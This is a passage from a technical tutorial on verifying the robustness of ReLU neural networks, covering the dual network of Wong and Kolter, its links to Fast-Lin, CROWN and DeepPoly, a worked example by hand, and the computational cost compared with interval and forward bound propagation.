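    start            δ_k = c                    ν_k = −c
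    linear layer     δ̂_i = W_i^T δ_{i+1}        ν̂_i = W_i^T ν_{i+1}
    ReLU layer       δ_i = S_i δ̂_i              ν_i = D_i ν̂_i
    end              δ̂_1, the gradient at x     ν̂_1

The opposite starting sign is only a convention. The important difference is between the diagonal matrices S_i and D_i. S_i has a 1 for every ReLU that is on at x and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. D_i has the same entries for stable neurons, but its entry for an unstable neuron is u/(u − ℓ), which is the fraction of the interval from ℓ to u on which the ReLU is on, and therefore the ReLU's average slope over that interval. For a neuron with pre-activation −0.5 at x and bounds of −1.5 and 0.5, backpropagation uses 0 and the dual network uses 0.25.

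If all neurons are stable, S_i and D_i are equal in every layer and −ν̂_1 equals the gradient of the margin, which is constant over the box. The two vectors are also equal if every unstable neuron has ν̂ = 0, meaning its output doesn't affect the bound. As ε shrinks, the activation bounds converge to the values at x, so for a small enough box every neuron is stable unless its pre-activation at x is exactly zero.

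The earlier network with margin 3.5 − g − h shows how much the backpropagated gradient and the dual network's result can differ. At x = (0, 0), both pre-activations are zero. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so backpropagation returns the gradient (0, 0), which would suggest that small changes to x don't affect the margin. The dual network uses a slope of 1/2 for both neurons and gives −ν̂_1 = (−1, 0). The margin does fall as r grows, from 3.5 at r = 0 to 1.5 at r = 1.

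Liu and colleagues include a short program for the dual network in their survey, and its function names follow the same comparison. The function `backprop!` handles a ReLU layer and takes its factor from `relaxed_relu_gradient`. The printed code adds ℓν for each unstable neuron, whereas the survey's formula has ℓ[ν]_+. Without the positive part, a negative ν raises the bound instead of leaving it unchanged. For the function max(r, 0) + max(−r, 0) with r between −1 and 1, the printed code would certify that the value is always at least 0.9, although it is 0 at r = 0.

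### A dual layer for each operation

Theorem 1 covers networks that alternate linear layers and ReLUs. Many later image networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past several operations and add it back in further on. Wong and colleagues extended the construction to such networks by treating every operation separately. They let each layer depend on all the layers before it:

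    z_i = Σ_{j<i} f_ij(z_j)      for i = 2, …, k

Here z_1 is the input, z_k contains the scores, and f_ij can be a matrix multiplication, a ReLU, a plain copy or any other function. A linear layer and the ReLU after it now count as two layers, so hats are unnecessary and the vector ν̂_1 is now written ν_1.

Give each equation a multiplier ν_i and set ν_k = −c. Adding the equations to the margin, each weighted by its multiplier, changes nothing because both sides of each equation are equal. Collecting the terms that contain the same z_i gives

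    c^T z_k = −ν_1^T z_1 − Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} [ Σ_{j>i} ν_j^T f_ji(z_i) − ν_i^T z_i ]

This holds for any choice of ν_1 to ν_{k−1}, so an upper bound on each bracket is enough to give a lower bound on the margin. The largest value of a bracket over all z_i is again a conjugate. The underlying function is zero at points that satisfy the layer's equations and infinite elsewhere, which restricts the maximum to values the layer can produce.

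Wong and colleagues define a dual layer as an upper bound h_i on this conjugate, together with a rule for computing ν_i from the later multipliers. With the input in a norm ball of radius ε, the whole bound is

    J = −ν_1^T x − ε‖ν_1‖_* − Σ_i h_i

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm.

For a linear layer z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, the bracket is

    ν_{i+1}^T b_i + (W_i^T ν_{i+1} − ν_i)^T z_i

For a linear layer, the bracket can grow without limit unless ν_i = W_i^T ν_{i+1}, in which case it equals ν_{i+1}^T b_i for every z_i, so the linear dual layer is exact. For a ReLU, the rule is ν_i = D_i ν_{i+1}, and the bound h_i is −Σℓ[ν]_+ over the unstable neurons. Substituting both rules recovers the dual network of Wong and Kolter. All the looseness in the sum over layers comes from the nonlinear operations.

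A residual block, the usual place for a skip connection, is

    z_2 = W_1 z_1 + b_1
    z_3 = max(z_2, 0)
    z_4 = W_3 z_3 + b_3 + z_1
    z_5 = max(z_4, 0)

The block's input z_1 occurs in two equations, so its bracket contains both ν_2 and ν_4. The bracket stays finite only if

    ν_1 = W_1^T ν_2 + ν_4

The multiplier ν_4 thus reaches ν_1 by two routes. One goes back through W_3^T, the ReLU's dual layer and W_1^T, and the other is a direct copy. In the forward network, the skip connection copies z_1 and adds it back later. The backward network keeps this connection but reverses its direction, so it copies ν_4 and adds it to ν_1.

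Keeping the connection can make the bound tighter. Suppose the input r lies between −1 and 1 and the output is r − max(r, 0), whose minimum is −1. Bounding the two terms separately gives −1 − 1 = −2. In the dual network, the direct route contributes −1 to ν_1 and the route through the ReLU contributes 1/2, for a total of −1/2. The input box lowers J by 1/2 and the unstable ReLU lowers it by another 1/2, so J is −1, which equals the true minimum.

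Each operation needs only its own local rule, so software can assemble such a dual network automatically, as it does for gradients, and there is no need to work out a joint conjugate for combinations such as max pooling followed by a ReLU. Wong and colleagues give dual layers for the hard tanh function, which clips its input to a fixed range, and for batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the mean and variance of a batch of examples. Their theory does not formally cover batch normalisation during training, because it makes the examples in a batch depend on one another. They therefore treat the scale and shift as fixed, as at test time, which makes the operation linear.

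### The same bound without duality

One can derive J without multipliers, by starting from the margin and replacing one layer at a time. Suppose the steps so far have shown that the margin is at least −ν_{i+1}^T ẑ_{i+1} plus a constant. At the output this is true with ν_k = −c and a constant of zero. Substituting ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i gives

    −ν_{i+1}^T ẑ_{i+1} = −ν̂_i^T z_i − ν_{i+1}^T b_i

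Next, replace each ReLU output z with a linear bound in ẑ. As in the dual, the upper edge of the triangle applies where ν̂ is positive and the lower line z ≥ αẑ where it is negative. Both cases give the same inequality for an unstable neuron:

    −ν̂z ≥ −νẑ + ℓ[ν]_+

where ν follows the rule in Theorem 1. Repeating the two steps down to the input leaves a linear function of z_1, whose minimum over the box is −x^T ν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖_1 plus the accumulated constants. The result is J, term by term. The multipliers are, up to sign, the coefficients of the linear bound at each layer.

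Salman and colleagues use this correspondence to connect several verifiers that were developed separately. With the fixed slope α = u/(u − ℓ), backward substitution is Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. Given the same activation bounds, Fast-Lin and the fixed-slope dual network compute the same bound.

DeepZ, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, computes the same number working forwards. It describes each neuron as a linear function of the input plus a sum of error terms. Each error term is a coefficient times its own variable, which ranges between −1 and 1 independently of the others. Sets of this form are called zonotopes. Each unstable ReLU adds an error term that covers the gap between two parallel lines, the upper edge of the triangle and the line z = u/(u − ℓ) · ẑ. In the worst case, the ReLU's output lies on whichever line gives the lower margin, as in backward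 substitution.

CROWN allows the two lines to have different slopes. It uses ℓ and u to choose the lower line's slope, α, so that the line stays close to the ReLU. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is αℓ²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than −ℓ and at α = 0 if u is smaller. With this α, the recursion in Theorem 1 reproduces CROWN. DeepPoly, also by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, gives the same bounds.

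These equalities hold in exact arithmetic. DeepZ and DeepPoly also account for floating-point rounding, which could otherwise push a computed bound slightly above the true one and invalidate a certificate with a very small margin.

The substitution argument does not require ReLUs. For any activation function between a lower line with slope a and an upper line with slope a′, Salman and colleagues obtain the backward rule

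    ν = a′[ν̂]_+ − a[ν̂]_-

and the intercepts of the lines go into the bound as constants. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations therefore have dual networks with the same transposed weights. Interval bound propagation fits the scheme as well. It results from stopping the substitution after a single layer, inserting numerical limits for the neurons there and starting again, which discards the dependence on earlier layers.

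Substitution is the quicker way to see that J is valid. Duality also shows that, under the earlier condition on the activation bounds, the best choice of α makes J equal to the minimum of the linear program.

### What the multipliers measure

Liu and colleagues derive the dual network a third way, using dynamic programming. This technique solves a problem with many stages by working backwards from the last stage and computing, for each possible state, the best result still achievable from there. They treat each layer as a stage and its pre-activations as the state. With the signs used here, the function for layer i is

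    V_i(ẑ_i) = −ν_i^T ẑ_i + γ_i

and its value is a guaranteed lower bound on the final margin, given the pre-activations of layer i. The constant γ_i collects the charges for unstable neurons in layers i to k − 1 and the bias terms of layers i + 1 to k. The bias of layer i is already part of ẑ_i.

In control problems, a decision at each stage affects the next state, but a trained network has no such decisions because ẑ_i determines ẑ_{i+1}. Without the relaxation, V_i would be the rest of the network, and its coefficients would change whenever a change in ẑ_i switched a ReLU. The linear bounds on the ReLUs allow one set of coefficients for the whole box.

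The number −ν for a neuron is the change in the guaranteed margin J per unit increase in the neuron's pre-activation. Economists call such a coefficient a shadow price. If ν = 0.3 and the neuron's bias rises by 0.1, J falls by 0.03, as long as the activation bounds and slopes stay the same. In ordinary backpropagation, the corresponding number is the change in the actual margin at x. Liu and colleagues note that LeCun and others connected backpropagation with optimal control in early work on neural networks.

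### Where the resemblance ends

The dual network cannot replace the classifier. It takes an objective c as input and returns ν̂_1, which has one number per pixel and does not indicate the image's class. ν̂_1 alone is not a certificate, because computing J also requires the image, the biases and the multipliers of the hidden layers. The dual network also cannot be trained separately, because it uses the classifier's weights and changes whenever they do.

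The dual network's slopes depend on the image. Two images usually have different unstable neurons and activation bounds, so their dual networks share the weight matrices but not the diagonal matrices D_i. The same is true of one image at two values of ε. The matrices S_i in backpropagation also vary between images, but a single forward pass at x determines them. D_i requires bounds ℓ and u that hold for every input in the box, and running the classifier on any finite set of inputs cannot establish them.

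## Where do the activation bounds come from, and what does a full calculation look like?

The backward pass needs the bounds ℓ and u for every hidden layer before it can start, because they determine the slopes in D_i and the terms in J for unstable neurons. Wong and Kolter compute these bounds with the dual network itself. The derivation of J doesn't require ẑ_k to contain class scores, so J can bound any linear function of any layer's pre-activations, including a single pre-activation.

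### One neuron at a time

Once we have bounds for layers 2 to n, we can bound layer n+1 by cutting the network off there and treating ẑ_{n+1} as the output. For the lower bound of one neuron, we set c to 1 in that neuron's position and 0 elsewhere, run the backward pass, and set ℓ = J. For the upper bound, we put −1 in that position instead. J is then at most the smallest value of −ẑ, so −J is at least the largest value of ẑ, and we set u = −J.

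This is not circular, because a backward pass from layer n+1 meets only the ReLUs of layers 2 to n. Layer 2 has no ReLUs before it, and its bounds have a closed form:

    ℓ_2 = W_1 x + b_1 − ε · (sum of |weights| in each row of W_1)
    u_2 = W_1 x + b_1 + ε · (sum of |weights| in each row of W_1)

These bounds are exact for each neuron, and interval bound propagation gives the same ones. The two methods differ from layer 3 on.

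The resulting bounds are valid at every layer. If the bounds for layer 2 are correct, its triangles contain the real ReLU graphs, so J correctly bounds layer 3, and so on up to the output. Loose bounds in one layer also widen the bounds of every later layer.

One could instead solve the linear program exactly for every neuron. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) describes this version of the recursion, in which the bounds for one layer become constraints in the next layer's programs. Wong and Kolter's digit classifier has 4,804 hidden neurons. The closed form covers the 3,136 in the first hidden layer, but the other 1,668 would need two linear programs each, one for each bound. That makes 3,336 programs per image, plus nine for the margins. Wong and Kolter avoid solving these programs by using the fixed slope α = u/(u − ℓ), which gives a valid bound without optimisation.

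### Algorithm 1

Running a separate backward pass for every neuron would still repeat much of the work. With the fixed slope, a backward pass from layer i+1 computes the product

    W_1^T D_2 W_2^T ⋯ D_i W_i^T c

up to its sign. To treat all neurons of the layer at once, replace c with the identity matrix, whose columns are the objectives of the individual neurons. The product for layer i+1 is then the product for layer i multiplied on the right by D_i W_i^T. Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 therefore stores the products and extends them by one layer at a time, so that a single sweep from the input to the output yields all the activation bounds.

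The algorithm keeps three kinds of stored quantity. Wong and Kolter write the first two as ν̂_1 and ν_j, but with the opposite sign to the vectors in Theorem 1, so they have different letters here:

- N has a row for every input coordinate and a column for every neuron of the layer being bounded. Each column is −ν̂_1 for that neuron's lower bound.
- M_j has a row for every unstable neuron of layer j and the same columns as N. Its entries are the values of −ν at those unstable neurons, which the charges require.
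- γ_j is a row vector with the contribution of the bias b_j to each neuron of the layer being bounded.

Let ‖N‖ be the row vector that contains the sum of absolute values in each column of N. The procedure is

    start:
        N = W_1^T,   γ_1 = b_1^T
        ℓ_2 = x^T N + γ_1 − ε‖N‖
        u_2 = x^T N + γ_1 + ε‖N‖

    for i = 2, …, k−1:
        find the unstable neurons of layer i and form D_i
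        add       M_i = rows of D_i W_i^T for the unstable neurons
                  γ_i = b_i^T
        extend    M_j ← M_j D_i W_i^T      for j = 2, …, i−1
                  γ_j ← γ_j D_i W_i^T      for j = 1, …, i−1
                  N ← N D_i W_i^T
        ψ = x^T N + γ_1 + ⋯ + γ_i
        ℓ_{i+1} = ψ − ε‖N‖ + Σ ℓ[−M]_+
        u_{i+1} = ψ + ε‖N‖ − Σ ℓ[M]_+

The sums run over all unstable neurons in layers 2 to i, each with its own ℓ and row of M. The vector ψ is what the network would compute at x if every ReLU multiplied its input by the matching entry of D_i. The terms with ε account for the adversary's movement within the box, and the last terms are the penalties for unstable neurons.

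The same matrices give both bounds. Replacing c with −c flips the sign of every ν but doesn't change its size, so only the charges differ. They depend on [−M]_+ for the lower bound and on [M]_+ for the upper bound.

Computing the terms x^T N and γ_j takes little compute, because it only requires sending a single vector through the network. But the absolute values in ‖N‖ and the positive parts in the charges require the individual entries of N and M_j. Wong and Kolter say that computing these entries is by far the least scalable part of their method.

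Reusing stored products also depends on the fixed slope, which keeps the matrices D_i the same for every objective. Wong and colleagues point out that without it, the bounds require a new backward pass for every layer. AutoDual, their generalisation to networks with skip connections, still needs only a single sweep as long as every dual layer is linear. It computes a layer's bounds only when an operation such as a ReLU needs them.

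*Provably robust neural networks* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), the published code, separates the two stages. The class `DualNetBounds` runs Algorithm 1 for a batch of images, and its method `g(c)` then evaluates J for any objective c. The code also includes a version that keeps the perturbed inputs between 0 and 1 as well as within ε of the image, because pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

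### A network small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and a single output, which is the margin:

    W_1 = [1  1; 1  −1]      b_1 = (0, 0)
    W_2 = [1  1; 1  −1]      b_2 = (0, 1)
    W_3 = [1  −1]            b_3 = 3

A semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The input is x = (2, 1) and ε = 1, so a perturbed input (r, s) has r between 1 and 3 and s between 0 and 2. At x, the first hidden layer outputs (3, 1), the second outputs (4, 3), and the margin is 4 − 3 + 3 = 4.

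The pre-activations of the first hidden layer are r + s and r − s. At x they are 3 and 1, and each can move by 2 in either direction because the weights in each row have absolute values that sum to 2:

    r + s     between 1 and 5      on
    r − s     between −1 and 3     unstable, slope 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4

The first neuron therefore has the factor 1 and the second has the factor 3/4. The first pass through the loop of Algorithm 1 gives

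    D_2 = [1  0; 0  0.75]
    N   = W_1^T D_2 W_2^T = [1.75  0.25; 0.25  1.75]
    M_2 = [0.75  −0.75]
    γ_1 = [0  0],   γ_2 = [0  1]
    ψ   = [3.75  2.25] + [0  1] = [3.75  3.25]

Each column of N has absolute values that sum to 2, so the adversary's movement costs 2 in every bound. M_2 has one row because the first hidden layer has one unstable neuron, and that neuron has ℓ = −1. The bounds for the second hidden layer are

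    first neuron      ℓ = 3.75 − 2 − 0     = 1.75
                      u = 3.75 + 2 + 0.75  = 6.5
    second neuron     ℓ = 3.25 − 2 − 0.75  = 0.5
                      u = 3.25 + 2 + 0     = 5.25

The 0.75 term is the height of the unstable neuron's triangle at ẑ = 0. It appears in the upper bound of the first neuron, which adds the unstable ReLU's output, and in the lower bound of the second, which subtracts that output.

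Theorem 1 gives the same numbers one neuron at a time. For the lower bound of the second neuron, the backward pass is

    ν_3 = (0, −1)
    ν̂_2 = W_2^T ν_3 = (−1, 1)
    ν_2 = D_2 ν̂_2 = (−1, 0.75)
    ν̂_1 = W_1^T ν_2 = (−0.25, −1.75)

The last vector is the negative of the second column of N. J is the sum of 1 from the bias, 2.25 from the input, −2 from the box and −0.75 from the charge, which gives 0.5.

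Both neurons have positive lower bounds, so both are on for every input in the box. Interval bound propagation cannot establish this. It combines outputs between 1 and 5 from the first neuron with outputs between 0 and 3 from the second, as if they could vary independently:

                      true range     dual network      intervals
    first neuron      [2, 6]         [1.75, 6.5]       [1, 8]
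    second neuron     [1, 5]         [0.5, 5.25]       [−1, 6]

The interval lower bound of −1 for the second neuron combines r + s = 1, which requires the input (1, 0), with r − s = 3, which requires (3, 0). No single input gives both values. The dual network avoids this combination because it carries the coefficients of r and s back to the input before taking the worst case.

### The final pass

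The last step bounds the margin, with c = 1. Since both neurons in the second hidden layer are on, D_3 is the identity and only the unstable neuron in the first hidden layer changes any multiplier:

    ν_4 = −1
    ν̂_3 = W_3^T ν_4 = (−1, 1)
    ν_3 = (−1, 1)
    ν̂_2 = W_2^T ν_3 = (0, −2)
    ν_2 = (0, −1.5)
    ν̂_1 = W_1^T ν_2 = (−1.5, 1.5)

The terms of J are

    −ν_4 b_3         bias of the output              3
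    −ν_3^T b_2       bias of the second layer       −1
    −ν_2^T b_1       bias of the first layer         0
    −x^T ν̂_1         the input itself                1.5
    −ε‖ν̂_1‖_1        the perturbation               −3
    ℓ[ν]_+           the unstable neuron             0

J =    0.5

J is positive, so the network predicts the true class for every input in the box. The unstable neuron's penalty term is zero because its multiplier, −1.5, is negative.

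Algorithm 1 computes the same value in its second pass through the loop, with N = (1.5, −1.5) and ψ = 3.5. It also gives an upper bound of 8 on the margin. This bound is exact because the margin equals 8 at the input (3, 0), where the unstable neuron's pre-activation is 3 and the upper edge of its triangle meets the ReLU.

One can check the lower bound by substituting the layers into one another. Both neurons in the second hidden layer are on, so we can drop their ReLUs. Writing g for r + s and h for max(r − s, 0), the margin is

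    (g + h) − (g − h + 1) + 3 = 2h + 2

The first neuron's output g cancels, which is why ν̂_2 has a zero in its first position. The true minimum of 2h + 2 is 2, and the network attains it wherever r ≤ s. The fixed-slope relaxation only requires h ≥ 0.75(r − s), so

    2h + 2 ≥ 1.5(r − s) + 2 ≥ 1.5 · (−1) + 2 = 0.5

The worst case for the relaxed network is the input (1, 2), where r − s = −1 and the lower line allows h = −0.75. The second hidden layer would then have pre-activations 2.25 and 4.75, and the margin would be 0.5. In the real network, h is 0 at this input, the pre-activations are 3 and 4, and the margin is 2. The entire gap of 1.5 comes from allowing one ReLU to have a negative output.

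At x, all four ReLUs are on, so backpropagation gives the gradient (2, −2). The corresponding vector from the dual network, −ν̂_1, is (1.5, −1.5), because the dual network uses the unstable neuron's slope over the box, 3/4, instead of its slope at x, which is 1.

Extrapolating with the gradient from the margin of 4 at x gives an estimated minimum of 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. This estimate is below the true minimum only because the margin 2h + 2 is a convex function of the input, and a tangent to a convex function never rises above it. For a concave margin, such as 3.5 − g − h in the earlier network, the estimate can be too high. The dual network's bound is valid in both cases.

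### How much each stage contributes

The dual network has two jobs in this calculation, bounding the hidden neurons and bounding the margin. Using intervals for one job or both gives

    hidden neurons      margin            lower bound
    intervals           intervals         −2
    dual network        intervals         −0.5
    intervals           dual network       0.32
    dual network        dual network       0.5

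In the second row, we combine the dual network's bounds for the second hidden layer as if its neurons were independent, which gives 1.75 − 5.25 + 3 = −0.5. Good activation bounds are therefore not enough for a certificate in this example, because the final pass also has to account for the inputs that the two neurons share.

The third row uses the interval bounds of −1 and 6 for the second neuron of the second hidden layer, so the final pass must treat this neuron as unstable, with a slope of 6/7. This subtracts 6/7 from the bound, and the two coefficients of g no longer cancel exactly. The result is 9/28, or about 0.32, which still certifies the input but by a smaller margin than 0.5.

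Stopping the substitution before it reaches the input can give a tighter bound. Once the dual network has shown that both neurons in the second hidden layer are on, the margin is 2h + 2. Because h is never negative, stopping there gives a bound of 2, the exact minimum. Continuing replaces h with a multiple of r − s, which discards the fact that h is never negative. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), the paper on DeepPoly, presents early stopping as an option for saving time. Every stopping point gives a valid bound, so a verifier can compute several and keep the highest.

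The output in the worked example is already a difference between two scores. A classifier normally has one output per class, and subtracting separate bounds on two scores can lose a certificate that bounding their difference directly would give. Singh and colleagues work through a network with the same weight matrices in its first two layers and inputs between −1 and 1. One score is at least 1 and the other is at most 2, which only shows that the difference is at least −1. Substituting backwards from the difference gives a lower bound of 1, because both scores contain the output of the same hidden neuron, which cancels in the subtraction.

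Verifiers therefore build the difference into the network before the final pass. The Fast-Lin algorithm in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) replaces the last weight matrix with the true class's row minus the rival's row. Its loop over the layers is otherwise the same as Wong and Kolter's: it computes each layer's bounds from those of all earlier layers.

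Fast-Lin repeats this loop in a search over ε to find a perturbation size it can certify. All the activation bounds depend on ε, so each new value requires the whole calculation again. In the worked example, J falls to zero at an ε of about 1.20, while the interval bound on the margin reaches zero at 0.5. The real network's margin stays positive however large the perturbation, because it is 2h + 2 when the second neuron of the second hidden layer is on and at least 3 when it is off. The limit of 1.20 therefore comes entirely from the relaxation.

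### The same scheme in a current verifier

Recent tools still compute activation bounds before the final backward pass. In *Certified but Private* (2026), which concerns zero-knowledge proofs of neural-network guarantees (proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim), the backward pass for layer k starts from numerical bounds on all earlier layers. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe an implementation in three steps:

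1. A forward pass with intervals gives every neuron initial bounds and identifies the neurons that may be unstable.
2. Backward passes from the hidden layers tighten those bounds. Each pass starts with an identity matrix, as in Wong and Kolter's method.
3. A final backward pass starts with a matrix C that has one row for each property to prove, such as one score exceeding another.

Luna chooses its lower slopes as CROWN does, so its factors can depend on the sign of a coefficient. It therefore runs new backward passes instead of extending stored products.

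The interval pass saves work because a neuron that intervals already show to be stable needs no backward pass. Skipping it is harmless for ReLUs, since a neuron that is always on has a factor of 1 and no charge, whatever the exact values of ℓ and u. A backward pass can still tighten a stable neuron's bounds, contrary to LeCates and Wu's justification that the interval bounds are as tight as CROWN's would be. In the worked example, intervals place the first neuron of the second hidden layer between 1 and 8, which makes it stable, but a backward pass narrows the range to [1.75, 6.5]. Only the second neuron in that layer, with interval bounds of −1 and 6, needs a backward pass.

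Luna can also skip the second step and run the final pass with interval bounds, a variant called CROWN-IBP. LeCates and Wu describe this variant as requiring less computation and being less precise. The third row of the comparison above uses the same method, but with Wong and Kolter's slopes.

With skip connections, several later operations can use the same layer's output, and a backward pass must collect the contributions from all of them before it continues from that layer. Luna counts the outstanding contributions for each operation and continues when the count reaches zero. Where the pass splits into two routes, Luna sends the accumulated bias terms along only one, because sending them along both would count them twice when the routes meet.

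Luna computes in floating-point arithmetic, and LeCates and Wu state that its guarantees hold only up to rounding error, as in other leading verifiers. Rounding can affect the bounds on hidden neurons as well as the final margin. If the true minimum of a pre-activation is slightly below zero but the computed ℓ is slightly above zero, the verifier treats an unstable neuron as always on and omits its term from the bound.

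## What does it cost compared with forward bound propagation?

In the dual network, the activation bounds take much more computation than the final backward pass, which starts from one objective per rival class, or nine for a ten-class problem. According to Wong and Kolter, most of the computation for the bounds comes from running a pass through the network for every input coordinate and a pass from an intermediate layer for every unstable neuron. For their digit classifier, this means 784 full passes and up to 4,804 shorter ones per image. They describe the whole method as a few more passes through the network, "though possibly with much larger batch sizes", and those batches account for nearly all of the computation.

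### Counting multiplications

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, give the cost of each calculation for a fully connected network. Let L be the number of weight matrices, n the width of the input and of every hidden layer, and n_L the number of outputs. Up to constant factors, the costs are

    ordinary prediction               L n²
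    interval bound propagation        L n²   (about two predictions)
    final backward pass               L n² n_L
    full dual calculation             L n² (L n + n_L)

In the last line, the term with n_L comes from the final backward pass and the term with Ln comes from computing the activation bounds. Hidden layers are usually much wider than the output, so the Ln term dominates.

In a network with four 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrices followed by a small matrix for ten outputs, a prediction uses each weight once, which takes about 4 million multiplications. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses each weight twice, once for the lower limit and once for the upper, so it takes about 8 million. A backward pass for ten objectives sends ten vectors through the four large matrices, which takes 40 million.

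The activation bounds of the first hidden layer have a closed form and need no matrix products. Bounding all 1,000 neurons of the second hidden layer requires the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which takes a billion multiplications. Separate backward passes need two such products for the third hidden layer and three for the fourth:

    prediction                                     4 million
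    IBP                                            8 million
    IBP and a backward pass for ten objectives    48 million
    full dual calculation                          6 billion

The final backward pass accounts for less than 1% of the last figure. (Putting L = 5 into the formula gives 25 billion, because the formula rounds 1 + 2 + 3 up to L².)

### A backward bound computed by forward passes

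With the fixed slope, the activation bounds of successive layers depend on these products:

    layer 3      W_1^T D_2 W_2^T
    layer 4      W_1^T D_2 W_2^T D_3 W_3^T
    layer 5      W_1^T D_2 W_2^T D_3 W_3^T D_4 W_4^T

The order in which neighbouring matrices are multiplied changes the number of multiplications but not the result. For a single objective c, starting at the right-hand end, next to c, takes the fewest, because every step then multiplies a matrix by a vector. For the activation bounds, starting on the left, as Algorithm 1 does, is better because each product begins with the whole of the previous one, which can be reused. In the example, this reduces the number of multiplications needed to compute the matrix N from 6 billion to 3 billion.

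The matrices M_j, which have one row for each unstable neuron, can cancel this saving. They add no multiplications if all neurons are stable and 3 billion if all are unstable, so the figure of 6 billion is the worst case for Algorithm 1. If one neuron in ten is unstable, the total is about 3.3 billion.

Multiplying from the left also means that Algorithm 1 computes a "backward" bound with forward passes. A row of N is the result of sending a vector with a single 1 forward through the network, with the biases removed and every ReLU replaced by its slope in D_i. A row of M_j comes from a similar pass that starts at an unstable neuron.

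These rows are, up to scaling, the generators of DeepZ's zonotopes. A generator is the vector that multiplies one of the zonotope's variables, and the centre is the point where all the variables are zero. In the notation of Algorithm 1,

    generator of an input coordinate      ε · (its row of N)
    generator of an unstable neuron       −ℓ/2 · (its row of M)
    centre                                ψ − Σ ℓ/2 · (row of M)

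The factor ℓ/2 appears because the zonotope is centred midway between the two parallel lines that enclose the ReLU. In the network worked by hand, the second hidden layer has centre (4.125, 2.875) and generators (1.75, 0.25), (0.25, 1.75) and (0.375, −0.375). The absolute values of the generators' first entries sum to 2.375, so the first neuron lies between 1.75 and 6.5, as before. Replacing the fixed-slope dual network with a forward zonotope saves no computation, because the two methods do essentially the same arithmetic.

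CROWN cannot share products this way because, as Zhang and colleagues note, its diagonal matrices differ from one output to the next. Two neurons in the same layer may need different versions of D_2, so there is no common product to extend. CROWN also needs separate passes for the lower and upper bounds of each neuron, whereas the fixed-slope method gets both from the same matrices. In the example, CROWN needs 12 billion multiplications to compute both bounds.

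CROWN can skip any neuron already known to be stable from interval bounds. If only one neuron in ten remains unresolved, CROWN needs 1.2 billion operations, less than the 3.3 billion for Algorithm 1. Algorithm 1 has to keep the columns of neurons that are always on, because later layers use them.

### Forward linear bound propagation

IBP carries two numbers per neuron and forgets how they depend on the input. A more precise forward method carries two linear functions of the input, one below the neuron's value and one above it. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, derive such a method by cutting CROWN's backward substitution short. To bound a layer, they go back one layer only and insert the linear functions already stored there:

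    lower function of a neuron = bias
        + Σ positive weights × lower line applied to the stored lower function
        + Σ negative weights × upper line applied to the stored upper function

The upper function follows the same rule with lower and upper swapped. Minimising the lower function and maximising the upper function over the perturbation set then gives ℓ and u, which determine the lines for the next ReLU. The rule assumes that no line has a negative slope, which is true of all the ReLU lines used here.

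The forward method requires a fixed number of matrix products per layer, so its computation grows linearly with depth, while CROWN's grows quadratically. The advantage is small in shallow networks. With four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the forward method takes about 6 billion multiplications, half as many as CROWN and the same number as Algorithm 1 in the worst case. With ten hidden layers, it takes 18 billion and CROWN takes 90 billion. Both methods require far more computation than IBP, in the forward method's case because it stores a coefficient for every pair of neuron and input coordinate.

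The forward method takes less computation but gives looser bounds. In the hand-worked network, the second hidden layer computes g + h and g − h + 1, and both neurons are on. Their sum is 2g + 1, which is at least 3 over the perturbation set. Backward substitution gives this bound because h cancels before the method replaces it with a line. The forward method replaces h first, using its lower line in the first neuron's lower function and its upper line in the second's. These lines are 0.75 apart and don't cancel in the sum, so the lower bound is only 2.25.

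With the fixed slope, the stored lower and upper functions have the same coefficients, which are the entries of N, and differ only in their constants. Forward linear propagation then amounts to keeping N and discarding the matrices M_j, which in this example contain the entries 0.75 and −0.75 that would have cancelled.

Lyu and colleagues also define intermediate versions that go back a chosen number of layers before inserting the stored functions. Another option is to use the forward method for the hidden layers and a full backward pass for the margins. They measured the average time to verify one image with a normally trained MNIST classifier on a GTX Titan X graphics card:

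    IBP                                             0.006 s
    IBP, then one backward pass                     0.011 s
    forward linear propagation                      0.027 s
    forward linear, then one backward pass          0.032 s
    CROWN                                           0.25 s

A backward pass adds about 0.005 seconds in both cases. CROWN's repeated passes for the hidden layers make it more than 40 times slower than IBP.

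### Memory and training time

Memory is often a tighter limit than time. CROWN needs matrices of coefficients between pairs of layers, and the largest has one entry for each pair of neurons in the two layers. For two layers of 50,000 neurons, that is 2.5 billion entries, or 10 GB at four bytes each. Forward linear propagation needs only matrices between the input and each layer. A CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph) has 3,072 values, so each of the two matrices for a layer of 50,000 neurons takes about 0.6 GB.

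Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN used more than 12 GB of memory to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. On a larger network, it ran out of GPU memory, and on a CPU it took about half an hour per image.

Training repeats this computation for every image in every epoch, where an epoch is one pass over the training data. Wong and Kolter trained their digit classifier for 100 epochs in about 5 hours on a Titan X GPU, or 3 minutes per epoch. They estimate that this is between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training takes.

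The number of operations is roughly consistent with this. The classifier needs about 0.6 million multiplications for a prediction. Extending N through its layers takes about 440 million, roughly 700 times as many. If every neuron is unstable, the matrices M_j bring the total to about 930 million, roughly 1,500 times as many as a prediction. The measured slowdown may be smaller because graphics cards process large batches more efficiently than small ones.

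Finding the largest certifiable ε for an image multiplies the computation again. Wong and Kolter used Newton's method and needed five or six steps per image. They call the exact calculation completely infeasible for ImageNet, a dataset of full-sized photographs. It would need a separate pass for each of the 150,528 values in a standard 224-by-224 colour image.

### Estimating the sums with random projections

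The bounds use only the sum of absolute values in each column of N, and Wong and colleagues estimate these sums without computing N.

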